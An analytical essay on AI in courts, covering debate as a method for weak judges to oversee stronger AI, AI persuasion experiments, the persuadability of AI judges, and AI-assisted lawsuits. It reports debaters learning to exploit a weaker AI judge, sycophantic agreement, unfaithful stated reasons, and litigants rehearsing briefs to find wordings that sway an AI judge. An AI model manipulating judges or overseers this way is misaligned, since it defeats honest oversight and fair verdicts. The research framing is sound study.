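|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | $170,000 | $140,000 | $310,000 |
| Manufacturer | $110,000 | $140,000 | $250,000 |

The dealer and the manufacturer disagree only about the first half, so the judge asks them to split that half again. Two sides that disagree about a total must disagree about at least one of its parts, so every round halves the number of invoices she has to consider. After ten rounds, one invoice is left. The dealer says it contains an overcharge of $900, the manufacturer says it contains none, and she compares it with the price list. If whoever is wrong about the last step loses, a side that has told the truth throughout cannot lose.

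Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. A judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP if a single advocate supplies a proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and is almost certainly much larger.

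Lawsuits often have no equivalent of the price list. Two advocates who disagree about whether a manufacturer acted in good faith can narrow the dispute to a single email and still disagree about what it shows. Even when each step can be checked in principle, the honest side has to know which step is wrong.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the manufacturer's AI estimates the dealer's lost profits using 1,000 assumptions that all look reasonable. The estimate is wrong, but neither side's AI can identify the faulty assumption. The dealer's AI can argue only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge picks an assumption to examine, she will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. She also can't reject every long argument that an opponent objects to this way, because a dishonest opponent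 could make the same objection to a sound argument.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover–estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that step. The estimator can doubt the whole chain without having to find the flaw. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, it can consistently give the whole chain only a 37% chance. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any of those estimates is wrong.

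However, the honest side needs an argument that is short enough or robust enough to withstand small errors in the probability estimates, and some true claims may not have one. If each of the 1,000 steps were 99.99% likely instead of 99.9%, the chain would hold 90% of the time, but nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an assumption about next year's car sales.

### Experiments with weaker judges

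Debate's early successes came when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked experienced human debaters to argue over reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. They answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time. Many of the mistakes in consultancy came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

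Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which suggests that better advocates on both sides can produce better verdicts in court. But the judges could trust that the debaters' quotations were real, so a debater arguing for the true answer had reliable evidence to point to.

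Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge but were more capable than the AI systems judging them. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone. An opponent seems to protect well against a misleading adviser. It is less clear that a judge does better with two highly capable advocates than with none when they cannot show her anything she can check.

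*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a jury facing superior advocates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The human judges had no expertise in the subject, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

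So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but more than two in five judges were still wrong after hearing both sides, when guessing would have been wrong half the time. The percentages fit 53 right answers out of 92, which is too few people to rule out that the judges ended up no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested something like a jury. When groups decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by each person's confidence gave 65.3%. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't help. Readers were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. But the discussions lasted ten minutes at most, and real juries may talk for days.

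None of this shows what happens when advocates are as much more capable than the judge as a superintelligence would be. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a growing gap, using four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best of the four at a given gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often in all four as the stronger AI improved. Training the advocates might also widen the gap. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge made the judge more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit its weaknesses.

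### AI against champion debaters

Because these experiments use evenly matched debaters, they reveal little about persuadability, which is how much a judge's decision depends on who argues a side when the facts and law stay the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. In its experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

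The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win cash bonuses of up to £1,000. On average they moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

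The same team pitted AI against professional canvassers who raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by 21 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

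### What changes in a courtroom

Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, whereas a court guarantees an opponent whose job is to point out false claims the listener misses. The debate experiments suggest that having an opponent matters a good deal. Rules of evidence also help. A lawyer can't simply tell a jury that a brake design has failed 300 times. Someone has to testify to it or produce the records, and the other side can cross-examine the witness.

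Page limits and time limits on oral argument would also limit the volume of argument that gave these AI systems their advantage. A more capable AI might not need that volume, though. It could read everything written about a judge's past decisions and use its 54 words for the argument most likely to persuade her.

Appeals are a weaker safeguard because appellate judges look for legal errors and mostly defer to the trial court on the facts. If a jury believed a brilliant but misleading account, its findings would often stand. Appellate judges are also human, and they would hear arguments from the same advocates.

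Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Voters may have months to return to their old views before an election. Jurors are more exposed in this respect, because they decide soon after hearing the closing arguments, and their verdict stands even if they later change their minds.

Trials differ from the surveys in ways that could make AI more or less persuasive. Trials are spoken, and a human lawyer with good courtroom presence may be more persuasive in person than in text, but he may also just read out what the AI wrote. The survey participants were giving opinions about policy, where there is often no correct answer, and had nothing at stake, while jurors have sworn to follow the law and know that somebody may go to prison.

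### From perfect advocacy to distrust

In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) imagines an AI that could write the most persuasive possible brief for any party. In the hopeful version, which he calls "the perfect adversarial system", money and talent no longer determine who presents the better case, so the stronger position becomes obvious. A neutral AI might also write a dissent in every case, ideally before the court decides, so that judges have to face the best argument against their ruling.

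Re points out that this depends on the best arguments on each side revealing the true state of the law, even when there is no right answer. He says they might not, because readers could believe whichever argument they read last, or different groups could each become more certain of what they already thought. He adds that AI might find such sophisticated objections to a simple, correct argument that an easy case looks like a toss-up.

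If that happened on both sides of a case, the arguments would cancel out. This may well be harmless where a judge can rely on a bank record or a signed contract. In other cases, the result would depend on who has the burden of proof. The plaintiff usually has to prove a civil claim, and the prosecution has to remove all reasonable doubt in a criminal case, so if two superhuman advocates left the judge completely undecided, the defendant would win. A defence lawyer who could always construct a plausible innocent explanation might make it very hard to convict anyone on circumstantial evidence, even if the prosecutor were just as clever. This seems quite likely where the evidence is technical or the law is vague. Lawmakers could respond by lowering the standard of proof, but that would put more innocent people at risk.

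Verdicts can depend on the advocates' skill only if the judge is persuadable and one advocate is more skilled than the other. The AI's 4.6-point advantage over the debaters is small enough that it would mostly affect close cases, and an opponent would presumably cancel some of it. But the AI converted many more of the people who began on the other side. The debate experiments can't show whether a skill gap would change verdicts, because their debaters were equals. Such an effect is most plausible when one party has a far better AI, or when a litigant with neither a lawyer nor an AI faces a superhuman advocate.

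Judges might also stop trusting argument. Re thinks this is at least as likely as the perfect adversarial system. His essay is mainly about the public reading judges' opinions, but the reasoning also applies to judges reading briefs. Good arguments persuade partly because they are scarce. Producing them takes trained people and time, so it is expensive to argue against clear law. If anyone could get a superb argument for anything, a superb argument would be no sign that its author was right. Readers would turn to other signs, such as who wrote a ruling, which groups applaud it and its likely consequences. Courts would look more like legislatures, and the guarantee of a hearing, which Fuller thought set courts apart from elections, would mean little.

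Jurors are unlikely to react this way, at least at first. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A judge who hears hundreds of cases a year has more chance to learn that she is easily convinced. Rather than ignore argument altogether, she might rely only on arguments that the parties can narrow to a point she can check. That would stop many tricks, but it would also disadvantage people whose claims are true but complicated.

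## AI as the judge

If advocates become too capable for human judges to follow, the most direct response is to make judges more capable too. A court could give a human judge an AI assistant that summarises the arguments and drafts the ruling. It could also let an AI judge decide cases at first instance, with a right of appeal to a human, or give an AI judge the final say.

Having AI assist a human judge seems the most cautious choice. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim et al., 2026) describes an emerging practice in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. But the judge is fully in control only in cases she could have handled without help, because if she cannot follow the advocates' arguments, she will also have trouble checking the model's work. If its summary of a damages estimate leaves out the one faulty assumption,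 she will probably never learn of it.

Appeals to human judges would be a weak safeguard for the same reasons they are after a human trial, and there might also be too many of them. If a cheap AI judge decided ten times as many cases and the losers appealed a tenth of them, human judges would hear as many appeals as they once heard trials. Making the AI judge's decisions final would avoid both problems, but the system would then depend on whether the AI judge deserves to be trusted.

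### Volokh's persuasion test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test for whether an AI could serve as a judge. Volokh, an American law professor, offered the essay as a thought experiment when no program could yet write a decent legal brief. In the test, an AI and ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's, Volokh would in principle accept the AI as a judge.

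Volokh chose persuasion as the standard because lawyers disagree about which rulings are fair or correct, but each reader can say whether an opinion has convinced her. This standard also makes an AI judge a small step from an AI lawyer. The program writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, estimates which one is most persuasive, and issues that one. Volokh would first use the program as an assistant and make it a judge once human judges found that they almost never had to revise its drafts.

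Some critics say that a program cannot really follow rules because it has no commitment to them and has never lived in the society that made them. Others say it cannot be wise or merciful. Volokh replies to both groups that litigants need wise judgments but not necessarily wise judges. If the panel cares about mercy, it can ask which opinions are most merciful.

A more serious problem is that the test rewards persuasiveness, the same skill that makes superhuman advocates dangerous. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of practice. That is reasonable if the AI is somewhat better than a good lawyer. If it could write an irresistible opinion for either side, a high score would show only that it writes persuasively. The test would still work if the right result were usually easier to defend than the wrong one, which is also what proponents of AI debate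 hope.

Volokh's test for findings of fact is better. The contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know who was lying, for example because irrefutable evidence turned up later. The organisers don't have to be as clever as the AI, because they only have to compare its answers with the truth. This method can't test whether an AI is right that a manufacturer's conduct counted as "good faith", because no later discovery can settle that question.

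### Measuring persuadability

A judge has to be open to persuasion, or hearing the parties would serve no purpose. But if she always sides with the better advocate, whoever can afford that advocate wins. Being persuaded by a point she had missed may improve her ruling, but being persuaded by a more polished version of one she had already considered does not.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how easily arguments sway AI judges. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of varying skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model given different amounts of time to reason, read the facts and one argument from each side, then picked a winner.

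The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should not favour any advocate overall. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those cases, persuadability is:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate won every case. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's share of wins.

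Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Depending on the judge, the better advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and 63% to 91% of the time in the most unequal pairing. The table shows six of the judges. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| AI judge | Better advocate wins (average pair) | Better advocate wins (most unequal pair) | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after hearing only the other side |
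|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The averages are slightly inflated because the formula counts any difference between two advocates as persuasion, even one due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided at random would score about 0.04 instead of 0. But the gaps in the most unequal pairings are too large to be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, a party would win 73% of the time if it had the strongest advocate and its opponent had the weakest, and 27% of the time if they swapped advocates.

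That is less striking than it sounds, because these cases had divided experienced judges. Suttle and Lillis do not say how much would be too much, and they leave the comparison with human judges to future research. So we don't yet know whether inequality between advocates would matter more with an AI judge than it does now.

A judge can have a low score and still be unreliable. GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest scores, but it changed its answer in 82% of trials when it was given only an argument against its first answer, and reversing the order of the parties changed 58% of its results. It apparently could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one. The best closed models mostly kept their first answers even when they were given only one side's argument.

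Claude Sonnet was an odd exception, giving way 55% of the time instead of 11% when the prompt also included its own earlier answer, which made the argument look like a user disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. When two opposed parties argue a case, there is no single user to agree with, which is a reason to keep adversarial procedure even if the judge is an AI.

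### Order, content and rhetoric

An AI judge's decision should not depend on which side's argument comes first, but eight of the 20 judges leaned significantly towards one position, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Others had no overall lean but still changed many individual results when the order changed. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its results when the order changed, but it also departed from its usual answer 8% of the time when given no arguments at all, so the order may have had little effect. Claude Sonnet changed 18% of its results but departed from its usual answer only 3% of the time without arguments, so the order probably did affect its decisions.

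The evidence is mixed on whether legal content or rhetoric persuaded the judges. When Suttle and Lillis set an advocate against a copy of itself that had been given a summary of the arguments from the real case, the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, taking between 51% and 68% of the trials. Content therefore helps, though usually not by much. Most of the judges were also less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. The models' training data presumably contained less Irish law, so if rhetoric mattered more than content, one might expect them to be more persuadable in the Irish cases. But the differences between countries were statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

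Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments and picked the more persuasive one. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The AI judges seem to respond to something that people don't notice or don't value.

### Formalist and inconsistent

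In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, as law students had, and changing its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

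In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none. Posner is not sure that this makes the models better judges, and asks whether anyone would want law students on the bench. When the law sets a vague standard, a judge who departs from the textbook answer may be using discretion that the law gives her. Still, a charming lawyer would lose one advantage before a judge unmoved by sympathy.

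Other studies found much less consistency. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions from American appeals with split decisions to three leading models of 2024, asking each question 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the same considerations.

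Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, rephrased each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that the answers also varied with the phrasing. These results are consistent with Posner's if the law was clear in Posner's experiments and the questions in the other studies were close. Newer models probably answer more consistently, but a close question may have no stable answer.

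A judge who decides cases by chance is hard to excuse. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job for settling a custody case by tossing a coin. Human judges' moods and hunches may be just as arbitrary, but nobody can test this by making a judge hear the same case 20 times. Anyone with a copy of an AI judge could run that test, and a losing party would have good reason to.

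### Use in courts and arbitration

So far, AI has mostly assisted judges. Surveys that Posner cited in his lecture suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said so in his opinion, although the case was decided on other grounds. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects to this use because private interests shape the models. *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* (Lat) reports that courts are also trying AI for routine jobs such as checking whether filings comply with court rules, and Lat would have let a "judge-bot" decide his own traffic ticket.

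Some courts have gone further. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, notes that numerous courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators.

Private arbitration may adopt AI judges faster than public courts, because the parties can agree by contract to almost any decision-maker. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for arbitration. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) are selling a rival product, Arbitrus. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* claims that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Its makers accept that language models are bad judges, but say that Arbitrus is a different kind of AI, a classifier. They also expect cheap private judging to gradually outcompete the public courts, which would give the companies that write the contracts considerable influence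 over who judges them.

### Rehearsing against the judge

Well-off litigants already try out their arguments on mock juries. Volokh warned that, with a copy of an AI judge, they could test thousands of versions and file the one that worked best.

Suppose the law is against the manufacturer, but one in 200 wordings of its brief would lead the AI judge to rule for it anyway. A lawyer who files a single brief has a 0.5% chance of using such a wording, while one who can test 1,000 independent versions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. The dealer can rehearse too, but the side with more computing power can make more attempts, and whoever files last can rehearse against the other side's actual brief. In the contest model, rehearsal makes the outcome depend more on effort and less on merit.

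Some wordings probably make an AI judge more likely to favour one side. Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that slight changes in the format of a question could lead to "wildly different conclusions", and warned that interested parties could exploit this. Based on Suttle and Lillis's results, a litigant might first try changing the number of arguments or opening with a precedent. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Opening with a precedent was associated with winning before some AI judges, but with losing before Gemini 3 Pro.

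A court could keep its program secret, but then outsiders could not test it for bias. Secrecy is impossible if the court uses an open-weight model, which Suttle and Lillis think many users will prefer for security reasons. The larger open models they tested were also easier to sway than the best closed ones.

A panel of different models might work better, because a brief would have to fool most of them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the models were mostly unstable on different questions, and all three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. But the models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of the questions and with the real courts on only about half. A panel would cancel out many accidental weaknesses but keep any bias its members share.

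A weakness in an AI judge could do more harm than a weakness in a human judge, because one program might decide most of a country's cases. A trick that worked once could work in every courtroom that used the program, and an attacker would gain far more by hacking it than by bribing one judge.

### Rulings that nobody can explain

An AI judge can always produce reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to its decision. Posner counts this among the main obstacles to replacing human judges. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their AI judges occasionally gave reasoning that seemed to favor one side, then named the other as the winner. Volokh replies that people don't know why they reach many of their own judgments either, and that a written justification can still show whether a ruling is defensible.

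People might be unable to understand a superhuman judge's real reasons for a ruling. The losing party would then have to rely on either a simplified explanation or the judge's track record. People already trust medical tests because of their track record, but no opponent gains from a patient's test result. A losing party who suspects that the winner found wording that manipulated the AI, or helped choose which AI would judge the case, has less reason to comply with the ruling.

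In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey extend this worry to institutions in general. They argue that institutions such as the rule of law stay legitimate because the people in them cooperate, challenge one another and answer for what they do. They say AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people. Volokh concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that if AI replaced junior lawyers, there might be no experienced human lawyers left some decades later to check its work. A right of appeal to a human would then be worth much less.

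Volokh's essay, written years earlier, also contains a reply to Hartzog and Silbey. Many people already resent the courts for being slow, expensive and biased towards the rich, and he suspects that fixing those faults would win more trust than the strangeness of an AI judge would lose. Attitudes can change quickly. In a 1969 poll, 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation, and in another poll in 1978, 60% did. Volokh's argument seems stronger for people who cannot afford a hearing at all, but Hartzog and Silbey's is stronger in cases that make new law, where the public needs to be able to argue with the reasons for a decision.

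### What would make an AI judge restore the balance

An AI judge would help only if it kept up with the models the advocates used. If a court took two years to replace its model, it would be using an old model to judge the work of newer ones, and the capability gap would return. But replacing the model frequently can make appeals harder. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could finish their experiments, and an appeal court that wanted to rerun a decision might similarly find that the original model was no longer available.

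The court could also run every case several times, changing the order of the parties and the wording of the briefs, and send it to a human if the result changed. With the best models, reversing the order alone would flag 11% to 18% of cases like those in the experiment, and presumably far fewer ordinary ones. The human judge would still face superhuman advocates, but mostly in cases where a ruling for either side would be defensible. Posner would prefer a person to decide those cases anyway: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

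Neither side in a dispute should control which AI program judges it. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other party could be fully compensated. GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice, not judging, but a company that could choose between judges that differed this much might win even with a weak case. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and approve only a program whose results both can accept.

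Commercial arbitration and small claims could plausibly meet these conditions within a few years, since the parties can consent and the alternative is often no hearing. Cases against the government are much harder, because the government would probably choose and run the program, and it also controls enforcement.

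## Cheap filings and forged evidence

AI is making it much easier to file lawsuits and produce evidence. A chatbot can draft a complaint in minutes, and other programs can produce a recording of a phone call that never took place. A person still needs about as long as before to read the complaint and check the recording. Courts can therefore receive more filings than judges can handle, or fail to catch forgeries. Government agencies have a similar problem with floods of public comments.

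### Cost as a filter

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting stories after AI helped push submissions to five times the usual number. Shah and Levy point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that a magazine can hire more editors, but only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale.

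American federal courts charge $405 to file a civil suit. For most people, writing the complaint was harder than paying the fee, because it had to show why a federal court could hear the case and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. People who go to court without a lawyer, whom American courts call "pro se" litigants, accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, and even the Great Recession barely changed that share.

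Cost is a crude filter. Suppose a lawyer would charge $3,000 to draft a complaint. One person has a 5% chance of winning $10,000, which is worth $500 on average. Another has a 60% chance of winning $2,000, worth $1,200. With the fee, suing costs $3,405, so neither of them sues. If AI drafts the complaint for nothing, suing costs $405 and both do. (This ignores their time and any later costs.)

*Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) argues that AI makes easier not only drafting but all of what legal scholars call naming, blaming and claiming. A tenant with a cough, for example, has to realise that the damp in her flat is making her ill, work out that the landlord is responsible, and then demand a remedy from him. Most people with a legal claim never pursue it, so the number of lawsuits could grow a great deal.

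### A court as a queue

Suppose a court can close 100 cases a month. If 90 new cases arrive each month, the average case takes about three days from filing to closing. If 99 arrive, it takes a month. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit. The formula is:

average time in months = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both capacity and arrivals in cases per month. A 10% rise in arrivals, from 90 to 99, makes the average case take ten times as long. This happens because cases arrive unevenly. A court with time to spare clears a busy week's cases in the next quiet week, but a court with almost none still has them on its hands when the next busy week comes.

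The formula assumes that a single judge takes cases one at a time, that cases arrive at random, and that each requires a random amount of work, usually small but occasionally very large. It gives a long-run average, which a court running close to its limit could take years to reach. Real judges handle hundreds of cases at once, and most of the time a case takes is spent waiting for the parties, so we shouldn't expect a real lawsuit to end in three days. The formula is still useful for showing that extra cases cause little delay until a court is nearly full, and then cause long delays.

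More work per case has the same effect as more cases. If each case takes 10% more of the judge's time, the court can close only 91 a month. With 90 arriving each month, the average time from filing to closing rises from three days to 33.

A real backlog would probably not grow forever, because judges would hurry and some people would give up on suing. Delay would then do some of the filtering that legal costs used to do, though not obviously better. It mostly discourages people who need a quick decision, such as a worker who has lost her wages, and helps defendants who would rather pay late.

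### What has happened in the federal courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) provides the fullest evidence. It analyses about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. Their share had been nearly flat before the release, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year. There was no significant jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up the new tools gradually.

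Total filings rose only 2.9%, from an average of 36,697 per quarter to 37,765. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell 3.2%. In the queue example, 2.9% more cases would lengthen the average time from three days to four if the court had been receiving 90 cases a month, but from ten days to more than five months if it had been receiving 97. So whether the extra cases matter depends on how full the courts already were, which varies from court to court.

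The change in the mix of cases matters too, because judges have to screen suits filed without lawyers for frivolousness and read them charitably. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries, which record everything filed or ordered in a case, to their cases. After ChatGPT's release, the total number of entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days averaged 64% above its pre-release average in a typical court. By the second quarter of 2025, it was 158% above. These totals rise with both the number of cases and the activity in each. Cohen-Sasson found a 54.7% rise in filings, so the number of cases may account for most of the 64% increase, although the two studies cover somewhat different courts and dates.

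The rise was concentrated in certain kinds of suit. The self-represented share rose from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights cases and from 11.23% to 19.51% in a mixed category of suits under other federal statutes. It hardly moved in intellectual property and fell in immigration and social security. TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer. Now the Courts Are Drowning* reports steeper rises for 2025 alone, with employment suits filed without a lawyer up 49% and Fair Housing Act suits filed without one up 69% over nine months. Growth in selected categories is weak evidence about a court's total load, though.

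State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because fees are lower and the rules are simpler. That is plausible, but many people were already going to state court without a lawyer, so AI may remove less of a barrier. Cohen-Sasson leaves the question to future research.

### Do AI-drafted complaints do worse?

To find complaints that AI had probably helped write, Cohen-Sasson checked 12,842 complaints from the two categories with the largest increases for three features. AI prose tends to have sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints scored high on these measures even before ChatGPT existed, so the meaningful figure is the increase over that earlier level, which was 13.9% of the complaints that people drafted freely instead of filling in a court form.

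The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged complaints from the same period. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs' win rates were 6.4% in the flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, but there were too few judgments to show any difference.

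Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Federal judges look for a plausible account of what happened, and chatbots are better at supplying citations. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a sycophantic chatbot may convince its user that a hopeless claim is strong. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. They also exclude pending cases, which may turn out differently from the ones that ended quickly.

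Shah and Levy found little change in the overall quality of self-represented cases, judging by how they ended. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's comparison, in which cases with flagged complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher. Only about 18% of the finished cases had flagged complaints, so the difference raises the overall dismissal rate by little more than a point.

### Why this does not prove that AI is the cause

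Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group of courts or litigants without it. Cohen-Sasson calls the design "descriptive and associational", and Shah and Levy also don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's paper still goes too far, because it ignores older reasons for suing without a lawyer, such as the state of the economy, and relies on suspect AI-detection software.

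The share stayed flat through the worst recession in decades, which weakens the objection about the economy. The detector's answers were easy to check on complaints from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged only one of 800. It found AI text in 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

The size of the increase is a better reason for doubt. More than a third of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release are additional to the old average, yet only 13.9% of freely drafted complaints show visible signs of AI, and the share is lower for complaints on court forms. Many people may have used AI in ways that leave no trace, such as finding out whether they had a case. If they didn't, something else accounts for part of the rise. Given the rise's timing and its absence from technical fields such as patents, AI probably explains much of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

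### Access to justice or overload

Much of this growth may be good. *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (Bibas, 2025) argues that the American system works for disputes worth perhaps $50,000 or more, and that free lawyers will never fill the gap below that but AI and simpler procedures might. If more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. Cohen-Sasson adds that even when a court dismisses a claim, it has at least considered it. Georgetown Law also criticises Shah and Levy for presenting people without lawyers as a burden on the courts.

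Filings can burden a court and still be entitled to a hearing. The many debtors who never respond to a collector's lawsuit take up almost none of the court's time. If AI helped them respond, many would rightly win, but judges would have to decide cases that now end in default judgments.

The evidence so far for better access is modest. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented litigants still very rarely win. The newcomers are also not mainly the poorest people. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

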